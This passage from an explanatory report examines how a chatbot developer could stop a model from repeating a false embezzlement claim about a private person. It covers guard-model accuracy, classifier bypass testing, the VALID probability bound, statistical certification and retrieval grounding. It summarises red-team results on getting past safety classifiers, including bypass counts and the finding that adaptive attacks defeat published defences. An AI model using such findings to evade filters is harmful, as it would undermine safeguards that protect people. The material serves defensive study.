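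Protection also varies by language. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), two recent guard models have a reported coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but much of their multilingual training data was machine-translated from English. The review also cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text, even when users weren't trying to get it. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the languages with the least training text.

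The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open-weight model, describes a test close to Venn's problem, which checked whether the model would go along with a lawsuit that had never happened. The model rejected the false premise almost every time, except in the one low-resource language tested. The test didn't include a separate guard, but it suggests that a developer should either name the languages covered by a promise to Venn or test any language the promise leaves unnamed.

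A checker can handle namesakes if it has enough information. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked five models whether pairs of records from the Mongol period referred to the same person. Five of the pairs had identical names but described different people. Given only the names, every model got all five wrong. With source passages about dates, relatives and politics, the models made no false matches on these pairs, and their only remaining failure was to give no verdict. Five pairs are a very small sample, but the failure with names alone is unsurprising, because identical names contain no information that could distinguish their owners. If an answer says only that "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement", a verifier can't determine which Orla Venn it refers to. The developer would have to block the sentence or make the model add an identifying detail such as "the florist".

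### A rare claim among a million answers

Even a very accurate checker can be wrong in most of the cases it flags if the target claim is rare. Suppose the product gives 1,000,000 answers that mention Venn, and 100 of them assert the claim. A checker that catches 99% of the assertions and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers would block 99 assertions and miss one. It would also block about 10,000 answers that don't assert the claim, so only about one block in a hundred would be correct.

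In general, if a share π of answers assert the claim, and the checker catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the checker would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless answer in 10,000. Raising the catch rate, s, would hardly help, because it is already close to 1.

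Published checkers fall well short of the example's 99% and 1%. At the rates that Hobbs and Hinson report, the guard would catch 82 of the 100 assertions and block about 228,000 harmless answers. Real answers about Venn would probably be easier to check, since most would have nothing to do with crime, while the benchmark's unsupported statements tend to resemble what the documents say. A stricter rule blocks fewer harmless answers but misses many more assertions. Hobbs and Hinson report that two of their models both confidently classified 5,911 statements as supported and were right about 5,837. That accuracy is high partly because nearly four-fifths of the statements in the test were supported. By these counts, a guard that blocked only when both models confidently agreed would wrongly flag about 1.1% of unsupported statements, close to the rate in the example, but catch only about 26% of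 supported ones.

A second check on the flagged answers would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same 99% and 1% rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real assertions and only about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. But two language models tend to misclassify the same sentences, particularly those that deny a conviction. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors overlapped less when they paired an ordinary classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the internal signals of the model it protects.

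The harm from 10,000 false blocks depends on what the product shows instead. If it shows an error message, the blocks have the same drawbacks for Venn as blocking her name. If it gives the approved statement about her, users get a true answer, though a less specific one than they wanted, so the developer can tolerate the false blocks that come with a low threshold.

This works only if the product can identify which conversations concern Venn. If the guard had to check every answer in case it referred to her indirectly, the same 1% rate would wrongly block ten million answers a week in a product that gives a billion.

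### How guards cope with ordinary rephrasing

Over many conversations, a model will phrase the same accusation in many ways, and an unusual wording can get past a guard even if nobody is attacking it. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how six open guard models respond to such variation. They had a small language model reword answers that a guard had already scored, without changing the meaning, and checked whether the verdict changed.

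At least one rewording changed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, but for under 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. Changing a verdict from unsafe to safe is the worse error for Venn because it lets forbidden text through. The figures overstate the risk from any single answer, since one changed verdict among many rewordings was enough to count. The same small model also judged whether each rewording kept the original meaning, so some rewordings may have been milder than the originals.

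Training can reduce the problem. Pinneri and Louizos trained the guards to give all versions of an answer similar scores, and the flip rate for confidently unsafe answers fell to an average of about 10% for the larger models and 7% for the smaller ones. The improvement was smaller for styles outside the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. In those styles, the larger version of Llama Guard still changed its verdict on 37% of confidently unsafe answers, down from 58%. A developer could train a guard for Venn in the same way on thousands of versions of the accusation. The guard would probably work well on newspaper prose but less well on unusual styles such as limericks.

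Rephrased questions are a smaller difficulty for a guard that checks answers. A user might ask "Why did Venn go to prison?" or "Is it true about Venn and the money?", but the guard only has to detect the accusation in the model's reply. It still needs the conversation to interpret a short reply. A "Yes" to the second question asserts that Venn was convicted only if "it" refers to a conviction, which may have been mentioned several messages earlier.

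### How guards cope with deliberate elicitation

The most thorough public evidence on users who try to defeat a gate comes from Anthropic's tests of its weapons filters. In the 2025 study, the company generated 10,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, of which 86% succeeded without the gates and 4.4% succeeded with them. The share of ordinary conversations that the product refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

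A twentyfold reduction to a 4.4% success rate is impressive, but a persistent user could still succeed. If each of twenty prompts independently had that chance, at least one would succeed 59% of the time.

People were better than generated prompts at getting past the classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early prototype, none of 183 participants found one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic put an improved version online for a week in February 2025. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a method that worked on every question. The demonstration was easier than real misuse in some respects, since an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and the company didn't update the classifiers during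 the week.

The January 2026 successor checks each answer together with the conversation that produced it. A probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others, including their own version of the 2025 design. They counted a bypass as serious if it worked on more than five of eight weapons questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

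| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Refusals in real use | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gates for prompts and answers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One gate for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap gate, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a stronger gate (2026 system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

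The clearest result is the saving in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run one of Anthropic's large models. It is less certain that the final system is more robust than the third. Testers found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, and the third system's rate would have produced between one and two. In about 1,700 hours, they found no method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had found such methods for the third system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

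Adaptive testing, in which people adjust their attempts to the specific defence, has generally found ways past published defences. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market is perfectly robust. Developers who use a trained gate can therefore promise Venn a limit on how often the claim will appear, and in some designs researchers can prove part of that promise, but none of these results justifies promising that the claim will never appear.

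### One claim compared with a broad topic

None of these tests involved a ban on a single claim about a single person. Such a ban is in some ways easier to enforce than a ban on weapons information. The developer knows Venn's name, what the claim is and that it is false. The developer can also collect every answer its product gives about her, have people label them, and test the guard on the kind of answers it will have to check.

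A single rule is also easier to apply than a long policy. On the simplest policies in SafePyramid, with about 16 rules each, GPT-5.5 identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases, though its error counts imply that it judged roughly 96% of the individual rules correctly. Smaller guards did much better when they checked one rule at a time. The average matching score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model that applies written policies, rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%.

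But Venn's rule has exceptions for the florist, for corrections and usually for fiction. When Zhang and colleagues added exceptions and conditions to their policies, GPT-5.5's exact matches fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. For most models, the exceptions became the main source of error. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, and ignored context that ruled it out. In Venn's case, a guard might allow an accusation because the answer mentions a florist elsewhere.

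An accusation against Venn is also hard to catch because it can be complete in one word. Useful instructions for a weapon take many sentences, so a gate has many chances to detect them, and an answer with half the details missing may be of little use. The probe in Anthropic's system averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single spike doesn't trigger a block. This suits long technical answers, but it could let through a "Yes" at the start of a long and otherwise harmless paragraph.

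Filters also wrongly block harmless questions more often when they are close to the forbidden subject. A weapons filter can have a refusal rate as low as 0.05% partly because most conversations have nothing to do with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged innocent scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did. Almost everything of interest that a chatbot can say about Venn is close to the forbidden subject, including the sentence that best clears her name.

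Deliberate attempts to elicit the claim matter less for Venn in one way, because a disguised accusation that ordinary readers can't understand does her no harm. But people trying to defeat the guard need only one sentence rather than detailed answers to eight questions. Some will have legitimate reasons to try: Venn's own lawyer may spend an afternoon trying to make the chatbot repeat the claim, and one screenshot would show that it still can.

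## Bounding and measuring how likely the claim is

A trained gate comes with test results but no proof, so its developer cannot tell Orla Venn how likely the target claim is under the worst possible prompt. One published design has a proof that caps the probability of each answer, whatever the user types. Without a proof, a developer can still test the product and calculate how high the failure rate could be, as long as future users ask the same kinds of question.

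### A guide that never receives the prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called VALID for keeping a chatbot on its subject. In one example, someone asks a health service's chatbot for help with tax fraud. VALID uses a large, capable model, L, to write the answers. It also uses a much smaller "guide" model, G, which learns only from text on the permitted subject and never receives the user's prompt.

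Each answer goes through four steps:

1. L writes an answer y to the prompt x. The software records L(y|x), the probability that L would write exactly this answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.
2. The guide computes G(y), the probability that it would have written the same answer with no prompt at all.
3. The software releases the answer if L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a setting the developer chooses. A smaller k is stricter.
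4. Otherwise the software discards the answer and L tries again. After T failed attempts, the product declines to answer.

An answer about health is fairly likely under both L and a guide model trained only on medical text. An answer about tax fraud may be likely under L, whose training text covers almost everything, but it is extremely unlikely under the guide.

The allowance grows with N because the ratio between the two models' probabilities compounds with each token. Suppose L gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.1. If the answer is on the permitted subject and the guide gives each token 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token, or about a thousand after ten tokens. If the answer is off the subject and the guide gives each token 0.01, the ratio is 10 per token, or ten billion after ten tokens. With a fixed allowance, the software would reject long permitted answers or release short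 forbidden ones. An allowance per token can separate the two kinds of answer at any length.

### Why no prompt can break the bound

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole product shows the user the answer y. On any one attempt, there are two possibilities. If L(y|x) is greater than 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), the software rejects y every time L writes it, so the user has no chance of seeing it. If L(y|x) is no greater than 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), the software releases y, but L writes it with a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Either way, one attempt shows y with at most that probability. The product makes at most T attempts, so

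M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × T × G(y) for every prompt x

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. A user can reword a question to make L more likely to write y, but this doesn't change G(y), and once L's probability of writing y passes the limit, the software rejects y every time. Emde and colleagues point out the odd consequence that anyone trying to extract a forbidden answer has to find a prompt that keeps the answer improbable.

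The bound holds even with a poor guide, though the limit may then be too high to be useful, or the product may reject many permitted answers. The bound holds only if the developer runs the comparison on every answer, so it covers the product but not a downloaded copy of L. In the terms used earlier, this is a worst-case guarantee with a small cap, but the cap applies to each exact string separately.

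### The copyright guarantee behind it

VALID adapts an idea from copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in training. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be under the safe model. (Here k is an allowance for the whole output, not for each token.) If V stands for all outputs substantially similar to the work, it follows that

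p(V|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(V|x)

The safe model could reproduce a long passage only by coincidence, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the passage's length, so the protected model is also very unlikely to reproduce it.

Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half, because training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would be impractical. If a work appears only once in the data, one of the two models was not trained on it. Their software then draws answers from the main model and rejects any that is too much more likely under the main model than under either of the other two. VALID's rejection step comes from this method.

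However, the safe model receives the prompt, so it will probably repeat a protected text if a user pastes one in and asks for it back. The guarantee permits this, which Vyas and colleagues consider reasonable for copyright and compare to pasting a text into a word processor. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying, because the definition gives no guarantee across many prompts. VALID withholds the prompt from the guide, so the prompt cannot raise its limit.

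Near access-freeness has other drawbacks for Venn. Copyright protects a particular wording, but the target claim harms her in any wording. Vyas and colleagues draw the same contrast between copyright and privacy, since a leaked fact violates privacy however the model expresses it. If ten websites repeat the same false story about her, both halves of the training data will probably contain it. Models also invent accusations, so even a guarantee that a model behaves much like one trained on nothing about Venn would give her little protection.

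### What the bound costs in good answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the software wrongly rejected 10% of permitted answers. At that setting, 95% of the off-topic samples had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the prompt. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and the guide was about a fortieth of its size.

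They also certified whole collections of answers by taking the highest limit for any off-topic answer in a test set. For the medical chatbot, they brought that limit down to 10⁻⁵ while rejecting 15% of permitted answers. The certificate covers each answer in the test set, which stands in for all off-topic answers because nobody could list them all.

PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, gives a better idea of how much users lose with VALID. A question counted as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID would have released the correct answer written out in full. L scored 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰, so the stricter certificate eliminated about a third of the correct answers.

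The results were much worse on medical questions from another benchmark, MMLU, where the score was 37.1% at a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. The guide had been trained on PubMedQA and gave many of the MMLU questions low probabilities. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on similar questions would help. A general chatbot would then need a guide trained on nearly everything people ask about.

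Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the rate of false blocks at the more lenient settings, while raising the limit on each answer only fivefold. The extra attempts take more computing time, and they help little at very low temperatures, where L keeps writing the same answer.

### The bound for a sentence about Orla Venn

Suppose an accusation against Venn is 12 tokens long, and the developer sets k = 2 and T = 1. The allowance is then 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Whether the bound is useful depends on the guide:

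| Guide's probability for the sentence | Average per token | Limit on the product |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁶⁰ | 1 in 32 | 2⁻³⁶, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2⁻³⁰ | About 18% | 2⁻⁶, about 0.016 |

The first limit is excellent. The limits for a million paraphrases of the same length and probability would add up to only 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 69,000. The second limit would allow a particular accusation in one of every 64 answers, which is too often to be useful. At k = 2, each token multiplies the limit by four times the guide's probability for that token, so longer sentences get lower limits only if the guide's average probability per token is below a quarter.

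#### Adding up the paraphrases

Venn needs a limit on the total probability of all the accusations, and the figure of a million paraphrases is only a guess. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this sum in practice, because the forbidden set is too large and too hard to describe. For sentences of one length, the sum simplifies to 2ᵏᴺ × T multiplied by the guide's total probability of writing any forbidden sentence of that length. To keep the total below one in a million in this example, the guide would have to write such sentences less than about once in 17 trillion attempts.

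The sum gives no useful limit for long answers. An answer of 300 tokens has an allowance of 2⁶⁰⁰, and an enormous number of such answers contain an accusation somewhere. Each has a tiny limit, but the limits add up to far more than 1, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The developer could instead run the comparison on each sentence separately. The earlier sentences then count as part of the prompt, and the bound holds for every prompt, so the total for a 20-sentence answer is at most 20 times the total for one sentence.

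Very short answers are also a problem. If the guide gives the one-word answer "Yes" a probability of 3%, the limit at k = 2 is 12%. The guide also never receives the question, so it can't distinguish a harmless "Yes" from one that confirms Venn's conviction. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer to a question about how often to file tax reports but terrible advice on how often to shower. They suggest training L to name the subject in its answers. In their medical analysis, they focused on answers of at least ten tokens.

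#### "Was" and "was not"

A more serious difficulty for Venn is that the guide has to learn from permitted text, which includes "Orla Venn was not convicted of embezzlement". Emde and colleagues admit that a guide usually cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They conclude that VALID can probably stop a model from discussing a subject but cannot make it say the right things about that subject.

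Allowing the denial leaves little room to limit the accusation. Suppose L gives the denial a probability of one in four, and treat both sentences as 12 tokens long. At k = 2, the software releases the denial only if the guide gives it a probability of at least 2⁻²⁶. The accusation uses almost the same words, so its probability under the guide differs mainly at one point. Even if the guide makes the accusation a thousand times less likely than the denial, its probability is still about 2⁻³⁶, and its limit is 2⁻¹², or one in 4,096. The limit is higher still if the guide is trained on the permitted sentence "Orla Venn, the florist, was convicted of embezzlement", because the guide then learns most of the accusation word for word.

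Leaving every sentence about the trial out of the guide's training text would lower the limit on the accusation's probability, but the product would also reject most corrections. This is acceptable in a product with a narrow subject, such as a chatbot for questions about tax forms, which has no reason to discuss anyone's criminal record. A guide trained on text about taxes would give an accusation against Venn a very low probability. In a general chatbot, VALID would protect her mainly by preventing the product from discussing the trial.

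### Testing without seeing a failure

A developer that can't prove a useful bound can test the product. Suppose it draws n prompts at random from real questions about Venn, runs each one once, and finds no answer that asserts the target claim. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean answers in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that

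p ≤ 3/n, approximately

The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful answers.

The value of a clean test depends on how many people will ask. The table compares the earlier example, in which users ask 500 questions a week about Venn, with a case in which users send 100 million relevant prompts a day. The second figure might apply to a world-famous person, or to a developer that has made similar promises to very many people.

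| Clean answers in the test | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a year at 500 prompts a week | Failures a year at 100 million prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 36 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About one every four years | 365,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | Practically none | 36 |

Testing is feasible for Venn, because about 78,000 answers without a failure would support a limit of one failure a year. At the larger scale, even a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ means about 36 failures a year, and showing that the rate is that low would take three billion answers without a failure.

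If the developer checks the answers with an automated checker that misses 18% of accusations, as Hobbs and Hinson's system did on its benchmark, a test with no detected failures supports a limit of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. This correction assumes that the misses are random. If the checker always misses one unusual wording, running more tests with it won't reveal that wording.

The prompts must also be sampled independently from the use the promise describes. Asking "Who is Orla Venn?" 3,000 times supports a limit only for that question.

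### Certificates based on a sample of prompts

Conformal methods extend this kind of calculation to products that adjust their own behaviour. A developer runs the product on a calibration sample, measures how often it goes wrong, and calculates a limit on how often it will go wrong in future use. The calculation treats the model as a black box, so it works for any model. Its main assumption is that future prompts come from the same source as the sample.

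*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, posted October 2026) applies this to a guard that works during generation. A guard model scores each claim as soon as L has written it. If the score shows too much risk, the software deletes the claim, goes back to the end of the previous one and lets L try again. If L gets stuck, the software randomly disturbs L's internal state to produce different wording. Kang and colleagues then run this system on a calibration sample and compute an upper limit on its average risk.

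When no risk is observed in the sample, their formula gives the same 3/n limit at 95% confidence. It also works for samples that contain some risk. For example, if the average risk score over 1,000 prompts is 5%, the limit is a little under 7%. The developer can also set a target, such as an average risk of 10%, and look for settings of the system that meet it. The method corrects for the number of settings tested, since one of many might pass by luck.

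The certified risk is the guard model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be unsafe. If the guard gives a low score to "The accountant in the trial went to prison", the certificate counts that answer as nearly safe, regardless of how Venn's neighbours would read it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guard's quality. They also prove that deleting and rewriting claims leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable answers unchanged, but they assume that one unacceptable claim makes everything after it unacceptable. This assumption fails for a correction that repeats the blog post's accusation before rejecting it.

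Kang and colleagues tested their system on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Every setting they certified for an average risk of 10% stayed below that level. The system took about seven seconds per answer, or under five with caching, while a method that wrote ten answers and picked the safest took over 40. An average risk of 10% would be far too high for Venn, though ordinary questions about her should produce much lower scores than attacks do.

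#### When the prompts change

This kind of certificate is an average-case guarantee, and it holds only while the pattern of use stays the same. Kang and colleagues warn that new kinds of question or new attack strategies may invalidate the bound. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which certifies the instructions given to a guard model, lists a different mix of attacks, different users and a different guard model as changes that can invalidate its certificate.

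Such a certificate can cover attacks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) explains that the certified pattern of use may contain any prompts, and it obtains a meaningful certificate for a collection of attempts to defeat safeguards. But the developer has to keep that pattern, the model, its sampling settings and its standing instructions fixed.

Users who adapt each prompt to the last answer are harder to cover, because their prompts are not independent draws from any fixed pattern. The certificate in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* explicitly excludes them. VALID's bound covers them because it holds for every prompt. A developer could use both methods, with a VALID limit for the plainest accusations and a tested average for everything else, but only the tested average would measure anything about wordings that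 the guide handles badly.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Plain sampling becomes impractical when a failure happens once in a billion answers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such a probability without waiting for the failure to occur. In a method that Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, attribute to Angell and colleagues, the tester alters a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. If p(y) is the probability of an answer under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one, the failure rate of the original is the average, over answers from the altered model, of

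p(y) / q(y) if y is forbidden, and 0 otherwise

If the altered model accuses Venn in half its answers, and each accusation is 500 million times less likely under the original model, then the original's estimated rate is half of one in 500 million, or one in a billion. A few hundred answers from the altered model might be enough to calculate this. The estimate will be too low if the original model has a way of accusing her that the altered model hardly ever uses.

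Another approach divides the path to a rare failure into stages that are each much more likely. If a tenth of cases reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on through nine stages, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹, but the tester never has to wait for an event rarer than one in ten. Parulekar and Liu apply this to a model's internal signals, with each stage bringing them closer to a state in which the model would choose a particular token.

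Parulekar and Liu compared their method with earlier ones on a benchmark from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The tokens' true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, which Wu and Hilton had measured by running each model on about four billion random inputs. Methods that searched for inputs leading to a given token often found none and estimated its probability as zero. A method that recombined internal signals tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

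For a promise to Venn, overestimating the claim's probability is safer than underestimating it. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous, because a developer could mistake a failed search for proof that the claim cannot appear. None of these methods is ready to support such a promise. The models in the benchmark had one to four layers, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and the rare event was a single token, whereas a claim can be worded in countless ways.

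Parulekar and Liu also describe a method by Jones and colleagues for predicting how risk grows from a small test to full deployment. It measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses extreme value statistics to forecast how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to produce it. The method suits Venn's situation because a few loaded questions may account for most of the accusations, but its forecast can't guarantee that the model will never make one.

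Nazeri and colleagues instead prove that a failure rate is at least a certain size. All possible answers to a single prompt form a tree that branches at every token. Their software explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to a harmful answer and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability of a harmful answer cannot be lower than this sum, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

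With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per test, ordinary sampling from two small open models found no harmful answers, so it could show only that the rate of such answers was below upper limits ranging from 4% to 28%. The tree search proved that the rate was above zero in nearly every test, with lower limits from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Most of these lower limits are too small to matter, but the largest is not. If each of 100 million daily prompts carried a risk of just over one in a million, the product would give more than a hundred harmful answers a day, even though a test of a few thousand answers would very probably have found none.

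## Tying answers to retrieved sources

A developer can also make false accusations less likely through retrieval grounding, in which the product fetches documents for each question and the model uses them to answer rather than relying on its training data alone. If Orla Venn's name appears in the training data only in a few trial reports, the fetched documents can supply facts about her that the model might otherwise guess.

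### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks "What happened to Orla Venn?" A typical product takes these steps, the last of which is optional:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "Orla Venn accountant trial".
2. A search program looks for matching pages in an index, which is a stored collection of pages arranged for fast lookup. It may match words, or compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text.
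3. The product selects a few pages or passages.
4. The model receives these passages with the question and writes an answer.
5. The model marks each factual sentence with the label of a source, and the product turns the label into a link.
6. A checking program compares each sentence with the passage it cites and removes any sentence that doesn't follow from it.

*CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of citations in AI search, used instructions meant to resemble those of commercial products. The model had to search first, answer only from the pages provided and cite every factual sentence. If the pages were relevant but imperfect, it had to answer with caveats.

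A model can fail to follow an instruction to answer from retrieved sources. Accurate pages about Venn can make the model less likely to write "convicted" after her name, but they can't rule it out.

The optional step is an entailment check, which tests whether the cited page supports the sentence. The check can be too lenient about partial support. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, counts a statement as supported if the page contains its facts "fully or partially". Under that rule, "Venn appeared at the trial and was convicted" could pass because the page says she appeared. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research tools, gives partial support its own label, which a product could treat as a failure. Partial support is common. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical research questions, 46.7% of the genuine citations only partly supported the claim beside them, and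 another 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

### Faithful, true and about the right person

An answer can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong or is about somebody else. In each row below, the user asked about the accountant, and only one of the three properties fails.

| Retrieved source | Answer | Matches the source? | Source true? | Right person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court report says that Venn the accountant gave evidence. | "Venn was convicted of embezzlement." | No | Yes | Yes |
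| A blog post says that Venn the accountant went to prison for embezzlement. | "Venn went to prison for embezzlement." | Yes | No | Yes |
| A newspaper reports the florist's conviction but gives only her name. | "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement." | Yes | Yes | No |
| An article quotes the blog post's accusation against the accountant and refutes it. | "Venn was convicted of embezzlement." | No | Yes | Yes |

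The last error is easy to miss because the source contains every word of the accusation. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined how models answer questions about documents and found that they tended to overinterpret the text rather than invent facts or numbers. When a news article attributed concerns to someone, the model stated those concerns as its own assertions. If an answer about Venn omits the words "a blog post claims", it becomes the target claim. A checker that reads only the quoted sentence would approve that answer, so the checker needs the surrounding text too.

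Adding more sources helps only if they are independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how models judge claims with and without supporting news reports. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of lies about invented people. In every condition, they accepted lies and truths about these people at nearly the same rates. Reports could also lead models to accept lies that contradicted known facts. One model accepted 6% of such lies when given the claim alone, 31% after three identical reports from different outlets and 51% after three reports in different words. A model may know little more about Venn than about an invented person, so it could treat a few websites that rewrite the same blog post as confirmation.

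If a page gives only a name, checking it can't prevent a mix-up between Orla Venn the accountant and Orla Venn the florist. *mimeo* (2026), a system that gathers the work of well-known people, first runs a search to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the system asks the user to choose a person, or stops if no user is present. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) describes replies that draw the possible meanings from the retrieved documents and, if there are only two or three, list each with a short answer. Such a reply could say that the accountant gave evidence at an embezzlement trial and that the florist was convicted of embezzlement.

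The product must first detect that two women share the name. In an example from *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system inferred that several people might be called Paul Walker because its documents conflicted. If every page the product retrieves is about the florist, no such conflict will appear.

### How often answers go beyond their sources

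For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, most often with sourcing, and major inaccuracies in 20%. In a narrower comparison with the BBC's earlier study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.

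Those figures combine several kinds of problem. Three studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, measured unsupported statements directly. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) analyzes summaries collected in March and April for trending searches, about half of them on sport. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test on difficult factual questions that Oumi, a company that builds claim-checking models, ran for the New York Times. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses health questions submitted in September.

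| Study | Summaries checked | Evidence used for the check | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7,491 | Full text of the cited pages | 11% |
| Webb | 1,609 | Only the passages Google linked to | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474 | Cited pages | About 43% of statements with a citation |

The rates are not directly comparable. Oumi's check counted a statement as unsupported even if the evidence was elsewhere on the cited page. Xu and colleagues could not check social media pages, which might have supported some of the doubtful claims. If the pages supported all of those claims, the 11% would fall to about 5%. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for their checker's strictness, but their corrected estimate still ranges from 31% to 55%. A further 21% of all statements in their sample were factual claims with no citation.

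In the study of trending searches, 7.0% of claims appeared in none of the cited pages, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with each other. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. A contradicted claim would be particularly harmful to Venn, because a link to a court report makes a false claim of a conviction look well documented. In the Munich case, none of the cited sources connected the publishers to scams.

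An unsupported statement can still be true. Oumi judged 91% of the summaries correct, but only 39% both correct and fully supported. When Oumi put 158 questions to two generations of Google's product, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between a summary's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. One explanation they offer is that the model writes mainly from memory and the product finds matching citations afterwards. A product that worked this way would keep repeating a false association with Venn from its training and would add links to it.

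None of these studies focused on private individuals. Many pages cover the subjects of trending searches, but a search for Venn might return only three, one of them about the florist. The published rates show that grounded products often add unsupported statements, but Venn can't use those rates to estimate how often a product will say, without support, that she has a conviction.

### Controlling what the model reads

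A developer can exclude a false blog post from the index. A simple program can guarantee that the product never retrieves that address again, even after the developer replaces the model. Like a ban on a string, the exclusion covers only the listed item. Other sites may have copied the post, and the model may have learned the accusation in training. Website owners can also exclude their own pages, but Xu and colleagues note that the controls available during their study also affected ordinary search results. The blogger who accused Venn has little reason to use them. The developer should not exclude every page that mentions the accusation, because that would remove the article that refutes it.

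The developer can also insert a correction into the context whenever a question concerns Venn. It might state that Orla Venn the accountant was a witness at an embezzlement trial and has no conviction, and that the florist is a different person. This gives the model an accurate source about the right woman, even if the search finds nothing useful.

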